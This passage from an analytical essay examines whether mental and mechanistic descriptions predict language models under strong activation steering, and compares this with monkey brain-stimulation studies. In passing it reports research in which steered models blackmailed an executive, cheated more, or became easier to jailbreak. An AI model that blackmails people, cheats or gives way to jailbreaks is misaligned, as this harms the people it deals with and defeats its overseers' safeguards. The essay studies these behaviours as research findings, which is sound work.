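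However, this explanation is easier to give once we know the result. If strong anger had produced even more blackmail, we could have said that the model was determined to make the executive suffer. If it had produced many insults and no threat, we could have said that the model was too angry to think straight. Anthropic presents the reversal as an interesting result and doesn't report that anyone expected it. The result therefore shows that a mental description can fit this behaviour, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

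Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and Anthropic suggests that removing the model's hesitation emboldened it. That's plausible, but steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail, even though we would ordinarily say that a person who becomes less nervous has become calmer. Perhaps nervousness holds people back from risky acts, while calm removes the urge to commit them. But here too, it would have been hard to predict which vector would have which effect.

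It is also unclear which mental change the steering makes. Anthropic found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant at that point in the text, whether it is the assistant's or another character's. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet, and only later for Alex's own situation. Adding the anger vector might therefore make Alex angry, make the people around Alex seem angry, or both. These changes might lead to different behaviour, so anyone predicting it has to specify which change they mean.

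Researchers could test this fairly easily. Before running the steering experiment, they could describe the scenario to a group of people and ask what a mildly angry employee and a furious one would each do. They could then compare the answers with the model's behaviour at each steering strength, and repeat the test for other emotions and scenarios. If people usually predicted reversals like this one, mental descriptions would have passed a demanding test, because it covers strengths where more steering no longer simply increases the behaviour. Researchers would still need a way to determine how much steering corresponds to fury.

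### Reports of injected thoughts

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could notice that they were being steered. Lindsey told the model in its prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" about some word into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the word correctly. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it reported no thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Of the four strengths tested (1, 2, 4 and 8), 2 and 4 worked best. At low strengths the model usually noticed nothing. At high strengths Lindsey describes it as suffering "brain damage" and becoming consumed by the concept. With "vegetables" injected, for example, it replied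 that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which doesn't answer the question. At still higher strengths it often produced garbled text. The best case for saying that the model has a thought and knows it has one therefore comes from intermediate strengths, because at higher ones the concept still shapes the reply but the model no longer reports on it.

Even in the middle of the range, the model's reports may overstate what it detects. Lindsey found that random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8 also triggered reports of an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably tell what it was about. In those cases, "It noticed that something was wrong"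 is a better description than "It noticed a thought about vegetables". The reports can also understate what the model detects. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a replication in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, found signs of detection in the middle layers that weakened before the model answered.

### Giving up the intentional stance

Defenders of mental descriptions can easily answer the extreme cases with Dennett's view of breakdowns. In his 1971 essay *Intentional Systems*, he wrote that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, unless someone designed the system to fail. People mostly use that stance for breakdowns, when the fault is easy to locate. Someone who sees that a computer is unplugged can predict, without considering its beliefs, that it won't answer typed questions. If a steered model is in a similar condition, we should use a lower-level description instead of asking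 what the model believes.

A steered model isn't quite like a broken machine, because every layer still does the same computation as it did before steering. The limit law can therefore predict the output without anything like a physical description, so the law is closer to what Dennett calls the design stance.

We also need to know when to change stances. We can easily see that a computer is unplugged, but the belief formula doesn't indicate that m = 3 is safe and m = 10 is not. Measuring how far steering has turned the activation from its original direction, for example, might give some warning. But such measurements belong to a mechanistic description, so we would need that description to tell where a mental one applies. This may not be a serious weakness. Doctors rely on blood tests to tell when a patient's confusion has a physical cause, and still find it useful to discuss what the patient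 believes.

The alternative is to keep the intentional stance but use looser words, such as "confused" or "obsessed". These words can be useful when they lead to a definite prediction. Lindsey writes that a model steered to "obsess" about a concept may recognise its obsession after a few sentences, by reading what it has written. We can check this prediction, and it would be false of a model that repeats one word without responding to its own text.

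More often, someone applies the word after seeing the output. The belief formula shows what this would look like in mathematical terms. We could add a "confusion" term, λ, for the share of occasions on which the model guesses:

probability = (1 − λ) · (probability from the belief formula) + λ/2

If λ is 0 at moderate strengths and rises to 1 at large ones, the new formula fits the whole range, including the fall to 50%. But we would have to estimate λ for every strength and persona from the same results it was meant to explain, so specifying λ would take almost as much information as the new formula saved.

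The extra term could also fit the data for the wrong reason. A model that was guessing would give "Yes" and "No" about equal probability on each question. A model whose answers no longer depended on the question might say "Yes" 90% of the time, and its average accuracy would be the same if half the correct answers were "Yes". We might call either model "confused", even though their answers to ten questions would make the difference obvious.

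## How far do features and circuits predict a steered model?

A mechanistic description can predict a steered model's output correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose researchers think that a direction in a model's activations represents the gender of a sentence's subject. They push the activations along it and, as predicted, the model fluently writes "she" instead of "he". But the push may have worked through parts of the network that ordinary sentences never activate. In that case the description explains little about how the model normally chooses a pronoun, and its predictions might fail when someone changes the prompt or pushes harder.

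Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often this happens, starting with interventions much gentler than clamping a feature to ten times its maximum.

### The right answer through an unused route

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research traced this behavior to a circuit. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

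In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for a single direction that carries the position signal. To test a direction, they ran the model on the same sentence with the first two names swapped, measured the activation along that direction, and copied the value into the original run. If the direction carries the signal, the model should then lean towards "John". They found candidates with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until copying values along it produces the intended answers, regardless of how the network arrives at them.

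A tiny network illustrates how such a search can go wrong. It has three hidden units and outputs whatever number it receives. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could have one, but it is 0 for every input, so only unit 3 affects the output. The table shows two ways to make the network output 5 when the input is 1.

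| Input and intervention | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no intervention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no intervention | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the sum of units 1 and 2 copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The intervention in the last row sets the sum of units 1 and 2 to 5 and leaves the difference between them at 1, so unit 1 becomes 3 and unit 2 becomes 2. The copied value comes from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, but reaches the output through unit 2, which is never active on ordinary inputs. Someone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network uses units 1 and 2 to carry the number, when it uses neither.

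Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found a version of it in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction inside layer 8's MLP, the simple neural network that processes each token's vector separately. According to the earlier research, this MLP contributes very little to the circuit. Even so, copying values along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, by 46.7%.

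The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the researchers' direction that lies in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%. That part has no effect by itself, so the drop suggests that the direction worked as in the last row of the table. Copying the MLP's entire activation made the model slightly more confident of the right name.

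Copying values along a direction in the residual stream worked much better, making the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. This reduced its preference for the correct name by 140.7%, where anything above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the direction that the circuit's later heads ignore lowered the reduction only to 127.5%. DAS can therefore find directions that the model uses, but a high success rate alone doesn't show that it has found one.

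Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with factual knowledge. They could make a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by copying values along one direction in an MLP, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of that direction. They also used this to explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact by changing layers that didn't seem to store it.

### Illusion or discovery?

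Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, replied a few months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reject the word "illusion" and argue that activations vary in many ways that don't affect the next step of the computation, so even a direction that the model uses will usually include a part that has no effect on that step.

To show this, they applied the removal test to unit 3, the only unit that carries the input through to the output in the tiny network. With the ignored part removed, copying from input 5 to input 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the original effect remained, so the test seems to reject unit 3 even though it is the right answer.

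However, this result depends on how we scale what is left of a direction after removing part of it. The calculation uses the shortened remainder, but copying a value along a direction requires a direction of length 1. If we stretch the remainder to that length, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' point, although they say it would strengthen it. The misleading direction passes too, because the remainder always lines up with the output weights, and copying along those transfers everything that the output depends on. The tiny network illustrates the problem well but is too simple to show whether the test works.

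Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments on GPT-2 deserve more weight. Copying along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, the best direction in the residual stream worked 70% of the time and the best one in the MLP about 4%. They add that log odds can fall by a large percentage when the model's probabilities have barely changed. For example, if an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log odds fall by about half.

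On this task, though, GPT-2 small typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction brings that down to roughly 6 to 1. Several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three parts with effects of this size would together change the answer.

The factual experiment is easier to criticise because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction could therefore succeed by forcing one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues doubt that it would work for any other fact. They would train on many facts and test on new ones.

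The two groups mostly agree about the measurements but disagree about what they are evidence for. Wu and colleagues treat an unused route as a fact about the network that interpretability methods ought to discover. Makelov and colleagues treat it as a fact about what someone can make the network do, which may mislead people about how the network normally completes the sentence. Researchers need to know about unused routes to predict what a steered model will do. If they use steering to explain the unsteered model, they have to rule out that the steering works through such a route.

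### Ordinary interventions leave the natural distribution

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask how often common interventions produce "divergent" activations, meaning activations unlike those from ordinary inputs. They note that some circuit experiments multiply feature values by up to 15, which seems likely to cause divergence. But divergence also happens when every value an intervention copies in is ordinary.

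Suppose a model's ordinary activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and make a new activation with the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. Its squared distance from the centre is

u₁² + v₂²

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points are on the edge of the disc, but the new point, (r, r), is √2·r from the centre, about 41% too far out. Ordinary activations take each of these coordinate values, but never both together. For points spread evenly over the disc, a random swap lands outside about 9% of the time. Grant and colleagues also prove that the only convex shape (one with no dents or holes) where swaps never land outside is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

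They then measured divergence for three common methods. The first added a difference of means to activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second replaced the same model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, without turning any feature up or down. The third applied a version of DAS to a 7-billion-parameter model.

For each method, they measured the average distance that points in a set of altered activations would have to move to match a set of natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Even the autoencoder's reconstructions diverged, although an autoencoder is meant to reproduce its input as closely as possible.

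Grant and colleagues don't conclude that these methods are invalid. If divergence alone invalidated an experiment, it would invalidate much of the evidence for features and circuits, as well as the results of strong steering.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence makes no difference because later layers ignore it. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and an intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

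W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

An intervention can produce an activation unlike any natural one without changing the layer's output. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless. They call it pernicious when it affects the output by switching on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The network in the earlier example answers yes when x − 3·max(0, x − 2) is above 0.5, and ordinary inputs put x near 0 or 1. Raising x from 1 to 2.5 leaves the total at exactly 1, so the change is harmless to the claim that the network answers yes. But it also raises the subtracted term, which is 0 on ordinary inputs, to 1.5, so it would undermine a claim about which parts of the network produce the answer.

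Grant and colleagues give an example in which steering has the intended effect through the wrong unit. A small network puts an input in class A when the sum of three units is above zero, and no unit can be negative. Each ordinary A input activates either unit 1 alone or unit 2 alone, and B inputs activate none of the units, so unit 3 is inactive on every ordinary input.

Adding the difference of means between A and B to two different B inputs made the network classify both as A. One activated unit 1, as a real A input might, while the other activated only unit 3. A researcher who recorded only the classifications would have counted both as evidence for the same mechanism.

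They then moved the second activation to the nearest point among all mixtures of ordinary A activations. Unit 3 became inactive, and the network no longer classified the input as A. This point is exactly halfway between the two kinds of A activation, so even an average of two valid activations can fail to work like either.

Pernicious divergence can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the context supplies a signal for another class, C. Normally the signal must exceed 1 before C gets a positive score. Once steering activates unit 3, a signal of 0.8 is enough to make the network choose C. With a weaker signal, the steering appears to have worked perfectly. This resembles Goyal and Daumé's finding that steered models still refused plainly harmful requests but became more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out such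 changes completely would require testing every context.

### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the right reason, so it is hard to evaluate methods for telling these from the others. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

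Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer:

a = max(0, u · x − b)

Here x is the input to that layer's MLP, u is the direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore 0 on all those prompts, and the model's answers to them stay the same. If an intervention pushes u · x above b, the unit affects the model's output, often by favouring one of the two answers.

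Liu and Chen tested 1,405,500 interventions in 928 set-ups. Some copied a whole activation from another prompt, some added a difference of means at up to five times its normal size, and others used distributed alignment search (DAS). They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer but no longer did so with the planted units switched off.

They then used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to score how well each measurement identifies the wrong-mechanism successes. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes have distances of 2 and 4 from ordinary activations, and two genuine ones have distances of 3 and 5. The wrong-mechanism success is further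 away in only one of the four possible pairs (4 and 3), so the AUROC is 0.25.

Distance from ordinary activations did about as badly in practice. On the gender task, the distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural neighbour had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. On the "is" or "are" task, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

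Distance may still help to compare intervention methods, even though it can't show whether a particular success was genuine. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained 30 mappings between activations and the variables they were meant to represent. The amount of divergence during training explained 73% of the variation in how well the mappings worked on classes they hadn't been trained on.

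### Testing the later layers

Liu and Chen did better by looking at what happens after the intervention. Their test records the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears:

contribution = (preference before − preference after) / typical preference

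Preference is the difference in logits between the two answers. A contribution of 0 means the answer didn't depend on unusual neuron values. A contribution of 1 means those values supplied as much preference as the model typically has on an ordinary prompt. The test counts negative contributions as 0.

The downstream test gives a harmless divergence a score of 0 if it doesn't change the neurons in later layers. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each detector to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. At that setting, the distance measures also flagged 93–100% of the harmless cases, while the downstream test flagged none.

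In the language models, the test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 for the kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their ordinary range. This is partly by design, because some planted units are always 0 on ordinary prompts. Keeping those units within range is almost the same as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these results as a sanity check.

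The hardest pathways spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each neuron's value within its range, so only the combination of values is unusual, as with a swap that lands outside the disc. The table gives AUROCs for these pathways. The last column shows results when the test first moves each later layer's activation towards similar natural ones.

| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Keeping neurons in range | Moving towards natural activations first |
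|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Is or are | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Is or are | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Is or are | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Is or are | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

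On the three larger models, keeping neurons in range gives scores of only 0.39 to 0.70. The modified test improves the scores in every case, but is still no better than guessing for Qwen on gender. Checking neurons one at a time misses much the same thing as checking whether a steered feature stays within its natural range.

### Searching for an effect finds the shortcuts

DAS relied especially heavily on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen trained it on models that already contained pathways of the kinds that visibly affect individual neurons. On the gender task, planted pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference in 81–100% of successes. On the "is" or "are" task, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2, whose own signal is strong on that task, but reached 76% in Qwen. DAS seems to use whichever pathway most easily produces the intended answer.

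Stronger interventions could activate the planted pathways even when the search used models without them. DAS directions learned from the unmodified Pythia models, then applied at up to four times their normal strength, relied mainly on planted pathways in 39–63% of their gender successes. A direction can therefore be accurate for the original model and still work through a different pathway when applied too strongly.

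Penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced the problem in GPT-2. DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of gender examples, down from 94–98%, and the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. But the penalty didn't make DAS reliable in general. When Liu and Chen kept the penalty but barred DAS from using the direction that carried the genuine signal, most of its remaining successes on the gender task came from the planted pathways.

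### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the downstream test on the same models without planted units. With standard interventions, such as copying activations or adding a difference of means, at most 0.8% of successes had a contribution above 1.

They also tried to provoke wrong-mechanism successes by preventing DAS from using the most obvious directions at the point of intervention. In Pythia-6.9B, they excluded the direction DAS had found without restrictions and the direction along which activations varied most. DAS still succeeded on about a quarter to a third of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes had a contribution above 1. This supports Wu and colleagues, since the simplest explanation is that the model's genuine signal is spread over many directions.

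In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, roughly 30% of successes on the "is" or "are" task had a contribution above 1 (49 of 154 when the search had to avoid one component of the activations, and 47 of 155 when it had to avoid four). On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these successes came from intervening on the last token at one layer, which pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Standard interventions at the same place produced almost no such cases.

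Liu and Chen call these candidates because nobody planted the pathways, so there is no label to check against. Holding neurons within range during the test may also make later layers react, which would exaggerate the contribution. Still, 30% is high enough that a researcher who found such a direction in Qwen shouldn't treat its success as evidence of how the model normally works.

The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which individual neurons went out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a route through attention. The tasks were simple choices between two words, which are much easier to test than an essay or a conversation.

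A coherent, expected output is therefore not enough to show that the model's natural mechanism produced it. The same applies when the description is mental. When the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to cheat, the label helped to predict the behaviour. But showing that the vector works through whatever makes the model cheat without steering would also require examining the later layers. If the aim is only to control the model, an unnatural mechanism may be good enough, provided it keeps working in other contexts.

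### When the circuit fails and a simpler law works

The small network with classes A and B also shows what happens to a circuit description as steering gets stronger. On ordinary inputs, unit 1 detects one kind of A, unit 2 detects the other, and unit 3 does nothing. Grant and colleagues added the steering vector once, but we can use their weights to work out what happens if we multiply it by α.

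Each unit eventually grows in proportion to α, at a rate that depends on the weights and the steering vector. The rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5, so a simple law predicts a total of about 2.25α for any input.

| α | Units 1, 2 and 3 for one B input | Total | Units 1, 2 and 3 for the other B input | Total | Simple law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 2 | 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
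| 10 | 2, 4.5, 14 | 20.5 | 2.5, 4.5, 13 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 24.5, 49.5, 149 | 223 | 25, 49.5, 148 | 222.5 | 225 |

At α = 1, the law is badly wrong, and the circuit description is right about one of the two inputs. At α = 100, the law is within about 1% for both. The circuit description still gives the right class but is wrong about how the network arrives at it. All three units are active, and two-thirds of the total comes from the one that was supposed to do nothing.

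The same thing can happen to a circuit in a language model. The account of how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John" depends on later heads receiving a signal about the names' positions. If someone adds a very large bridge vector to the residual stream, normalisation shrinks that signal along with everything else from the prompt. Someone who knew only the circuit would have no reason to expect words about bridges. The next-token probabilities can instead be predicted from the limit law, which doesn't involve names or attention heads.

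A researcher could also look at which units are active at α = 10 and describe a new circuit for the steered model. If they do this only after seeing the result, they have the same problem as someone who decides afterwards that the model was confused. In the small network, we can avoid this by calculating from the weights when each unit turns on. For one of the inputs, unit 3 turns on when α passes 2/3, unit 2 at 1 and unit 1 at 2. In a language model with many layers and thousands of neurons in each, calculating every threshold could take as much computation as running the model.

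## Does strong brain stimulation defeat mental description too?

An electric current strong enough to cause a seizure makes a person's limbs jerk whatever the person believes or wants. Nobody concludes that the person has no beliefs or desires. This suggests a reply to anyone who treats a steered model's gibberish as evidence that the model has none. We can call it the parity argument:

1. People have beliefs and desires.
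2. Strong enough stimulation of a person's brain produces behaviour that those beliefs and desires don't predict.
3. So a system can have beliefs and desires that don't predict its behaviour under strong stimulation.
4. So a failure of this kind in a steered model doesn't, by itself, show that the model lacks them.

The argument's logic seems sound, since one real example is enough to establish the third step. The argument also fits Dennett's view that breakdowns call for a different stance. It remains unclear how closely brain stimulation resembles steering. A seizure is a crude comparison, but neuroscientists have also stimulated small parts of monkeys' brains with currents of different strengths and measured the effect on the animals' judgements.

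### Weak currents and judgements of motion

Salzman, Britten and Newsome published the best-known of these experiments in 1990. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the task. A monkey watched a patch of dots in which some moved together in one of two opposite directions and the rest moved at random. It then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right.

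The researchers stimulated the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where over 90% of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons usually prefer the same direction. At each site, they first recorded which direction the neurons preferred, then applied pulses of 10 microamps (µA) on a random half of the trials. A current this weak directly activates only neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip.

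If the monkey relies on these neurons to judge motion, stimulating them should push its judgements towards the neurons' preferred direction. The current shifted judgements by a statistically significant amount at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and 29 of those 30 shifts were in the predicted direction. At two sites only 250 micrometres apart, it pushed the monkey's judgements in opposite directions. When the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons didn't cover, the effect was much weaker or absent. This suggests that the current probably changed what the monkey saw and not just where it moved its eyes.

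The size of the effect can be expressed in dots. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and in another the figure was 20.1%. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, calculate such figures from the formula

log odds of choosing the preferred direction = β₀ + β₁I + β₂C

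C is the percentage of dots moving together, negative if they move in the opposite direction. I is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off, and β₀ is the monkey's overall bias. Turning on the current has the same effect as raising C by β₁/β₂. Suppose the monkey has no bias, each 1% of dots adds 0.1 to the log odds, and the current adds 0.77.

| Dots moving together | Chooses preferred direction, current off | Chooses preferred direction, current on |
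|---|---|---|
| 7.7% in the opposite direction | 32% | 50% |
| None | 50% | 68% |
| 7.7% in the preferred direction | 68% | 82% |

This has nearly the same form as the formula that Bigelow and colleagues used for steered language models, with the dots in place of the examples in the prompt and the current in place of the steering vector. It also has the same weakness, because a current that made the monkey favour one light without affecting what it saw could produce the same choices.

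### What the monkeys would bet

Fetsch and colleagues dealt with this by measuring a second behaviour. On half the trials, after the dots had disappeared, they offered two monkeys a third option, a guaranteed but smaller drink for not answering. Monkeys take this option more often when the motion is weak or brief, so their choice gives some indication of how confident they are.

The researchers stimulated 63 sites in MT and a neighbouring motion area with 5 to 10 µA. The current made the monkeys opt out less often when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction and more often when they moved the other way. This is what we would expect if the current supplied evidence that agreed or conflicted with what the monkey saw. If the unnatural activity had made the monkeys generally unsure, we would expect them to opt out more often in both cases.

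Fetsch and colleagues then estimated the effect of the current from the opt-out choices alone, and used that estimate to predict the choices of direction accurately. A single change in evidence therefore accounted for both which direction the monkeys chose and how willing they were to bet on it. The main tests of the belief formula for language models, by contrast, involved predicting only one behaviour.

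The monkeys' desires also seemed to matter during stimulation. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* found that when monkeys judged which way a cylinder was rotating, the current influenced their judgments less if a larger reward was available. At one site the reduction was about 30%.

### What stronger currents did

Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome (1993) later varied the current in MT. At 80 µA, the push towards the preferred direction disappeared and the monkeys did worse at the task overall, according to a review by Cicmil and Krug (2015), *Playing the electric light orchestra*. The usual explanation is that a stronger current spreads to neighbouring groups of neurons with different preferred directions. The groups' signals partly cancel out, so the current no longer favours one direction, and it masks some of the information from the dots.

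Fetsch and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the current to 75 µA at eight sites. (Their pulses were twice as long as those in the 1993 study, so each delivered nearly twice the charge despite the slightly lower current.)

| | 5–10 µA | 75 µA |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of direction | Shifted towards the preferred direction | Less accurate overall |
| Sensitivity to motion | 17% lower | Clearly reduced |
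| Opting out | Slightly less often overall | 49% of trials, up from 45% without the current |
| Model needed | Added evidence and a little noise | A more elaborate model |

So "the current adds evidence of rightward motion" describes the effect well at 10 µA but badly at 75 µA. A mental description still fits the monkeys' behavior at the stronger current, though. They opted out more often, especially when the motion was strong and the task would normally have been easy. "The monkey can't see the motion clearly and is less sure of its answer" describes this quite well. The monkeys also still looked at the lights and worked for their drink.

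These experiments therefore support a weaker version of the parity argument's second step. They show that one mental description can fail as stimulation gets stronger, in an animal that most people would say has beliefs of some kind. But none of them produced behaviour as disordered as a steered model repeating one word, so we still have to rely on cases like the seizure for that.

One reason for the difference is where the interference occurs. MT is a small part of the brain, and disrupting it leaves the monkey's knowledge of the task, its thirst and its control of its eyes largely intact. A large steering vector in the residual stream changes the input to every later layer. Steering a few attention heads, as Izawa and colleagues did, is closer to stimulating MT. It kept the text coherent while producing more of the trait in most of their comparisons.

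Another difference is that a person having a seizure usually stops speaking, but a steered language model keeps producing tokens. We might therefore compare the thousandth "happiness" to a jerking limb rather than to speech. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a belief behind the word, or to treat the lack of one as evidence against describing the model in mental terms.

### Should stimulation stay within natural patterns?

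Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, argue that stimulation is easiest to learn from when it follows the brain's own patterns of activity. They imagine a Martian who studies a clock by moving its atoms. The Martian would learn very little by moving each atom separately, and much more by turning a whole cogwheel, which keeps its atoms in their usual positions relative to each other.

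Jazayeri and Afraz apply this to the brain by representing the activity of N neurons as a point in a space with N dimensions. During a given task, the neurons produce only some of the possible combinations of activity, and Jazayeri and Afraz call this set the intrinsic manifold. Stimulation is on-manifold if it moves the activity to another point in the set, and off-manifold if it moves the activity outside the set. As in the artificial networks that Grant and colleagues studied, a combination can fall outside the set even when each neuron's activity is ordinary.

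The distinction matters most when stimulation fails to have the expected effect. If an on-manifold change leaves behaviour the same, either the neurons don't control the behaviour or the experimenter needs to change others as well. If an off-manifold change does nothing, it is also possible that the neurons control the behaviour, but not through the pattern the experimenter imposed. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore rank negative results from off-manifold changes among the least informative. They cite an experiment in which silencing a movement-planning region on one side of a mouse's brain did not disrupt the signals for the planned movement. Silencing it on both sides did, apparently because each side can compensate for the other.

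On this view, the experiments in MT worked because neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same direction of motion. A weak current raises their activity together, much as real motion would, so the resulting activity stays close to the manifold even though the stimulation is crude. A current that spreads to neurons tuned to opposing directions produces a combination of activity that real motion seldom would.

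Sadtler and colleagues (2014) used a brain-computer interface and found evidence that the manifold reflects a real limit in the brain. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the possibility that it reflects the experimenter's choice of task more than any such limit, since most laboratory tasks are simple. With a brain-computer interface, as *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains, an animal moves a cursor with its neural activity alone, and a decoder chosen by the experimenters determines which activity produces which movement. The experimenters can therefore change the decoder and see whether the animal adapts. The monkeys adapted fairly easily when their existing patterns were enough to control the cursor, but they had much more difficulty when they needed patterns outside the manifold, even though they had a reason to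 produce them.

Similarly, under certain assumptions, no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces in a language model. If Jazayeri and Afraz are right, a description's failure under extreme steering is only weak evidence against it, whether the description is mental or mechanistic.

### What unnatural stimulation can teach

Jazayeri and Afraz accept that off-manifold stimulation can be useful. If it changes behaviour in a specific and predictable way, researchers may even learn more from it than from natural stimulation, because it also shows which parts of the natural pattern don't matter. For example, researchers cooled a brain region that is active when songbirds sing. The cooling slowed the activity down, which doesn't normally happen, and the birds sang the same song more slowly, so the region controls the song's speed.

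Stimulating human visual cortex also produces activity unlike any that normal sight produces. People usually report a small spot of light, which one patient compared to a star in the sky. Cicmil and Krug describe reports of "unreal" colours, as if "from another world". People can still describe these strange experiences and point to where they appear, and the locations match the brain's known map of the visual field. An unnatural cause can thus produce a state that fits an ordinary mental description, such as seeing a light. Fetsch and colleagues make much the same point about their monkeys, whose confidence stayed consistent with their choices even though such artificial activity could easily have disrupted that link.

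The order of experiments may matter too. When scientists stimulated the human retina with spots of light about as wide as a single cone (a colour-sensitive cell), people saw a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz consider this finding extremely valuable now that we know how colour vision works. But if researchers had begun with such experiments, they might have missed the basic principle that colour vision depends on three types of cone. By the same reasoning, extreme steering would be most useful for models whose ordinary behaviour researchers already understand fairly well.

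### Where the parity argument stops

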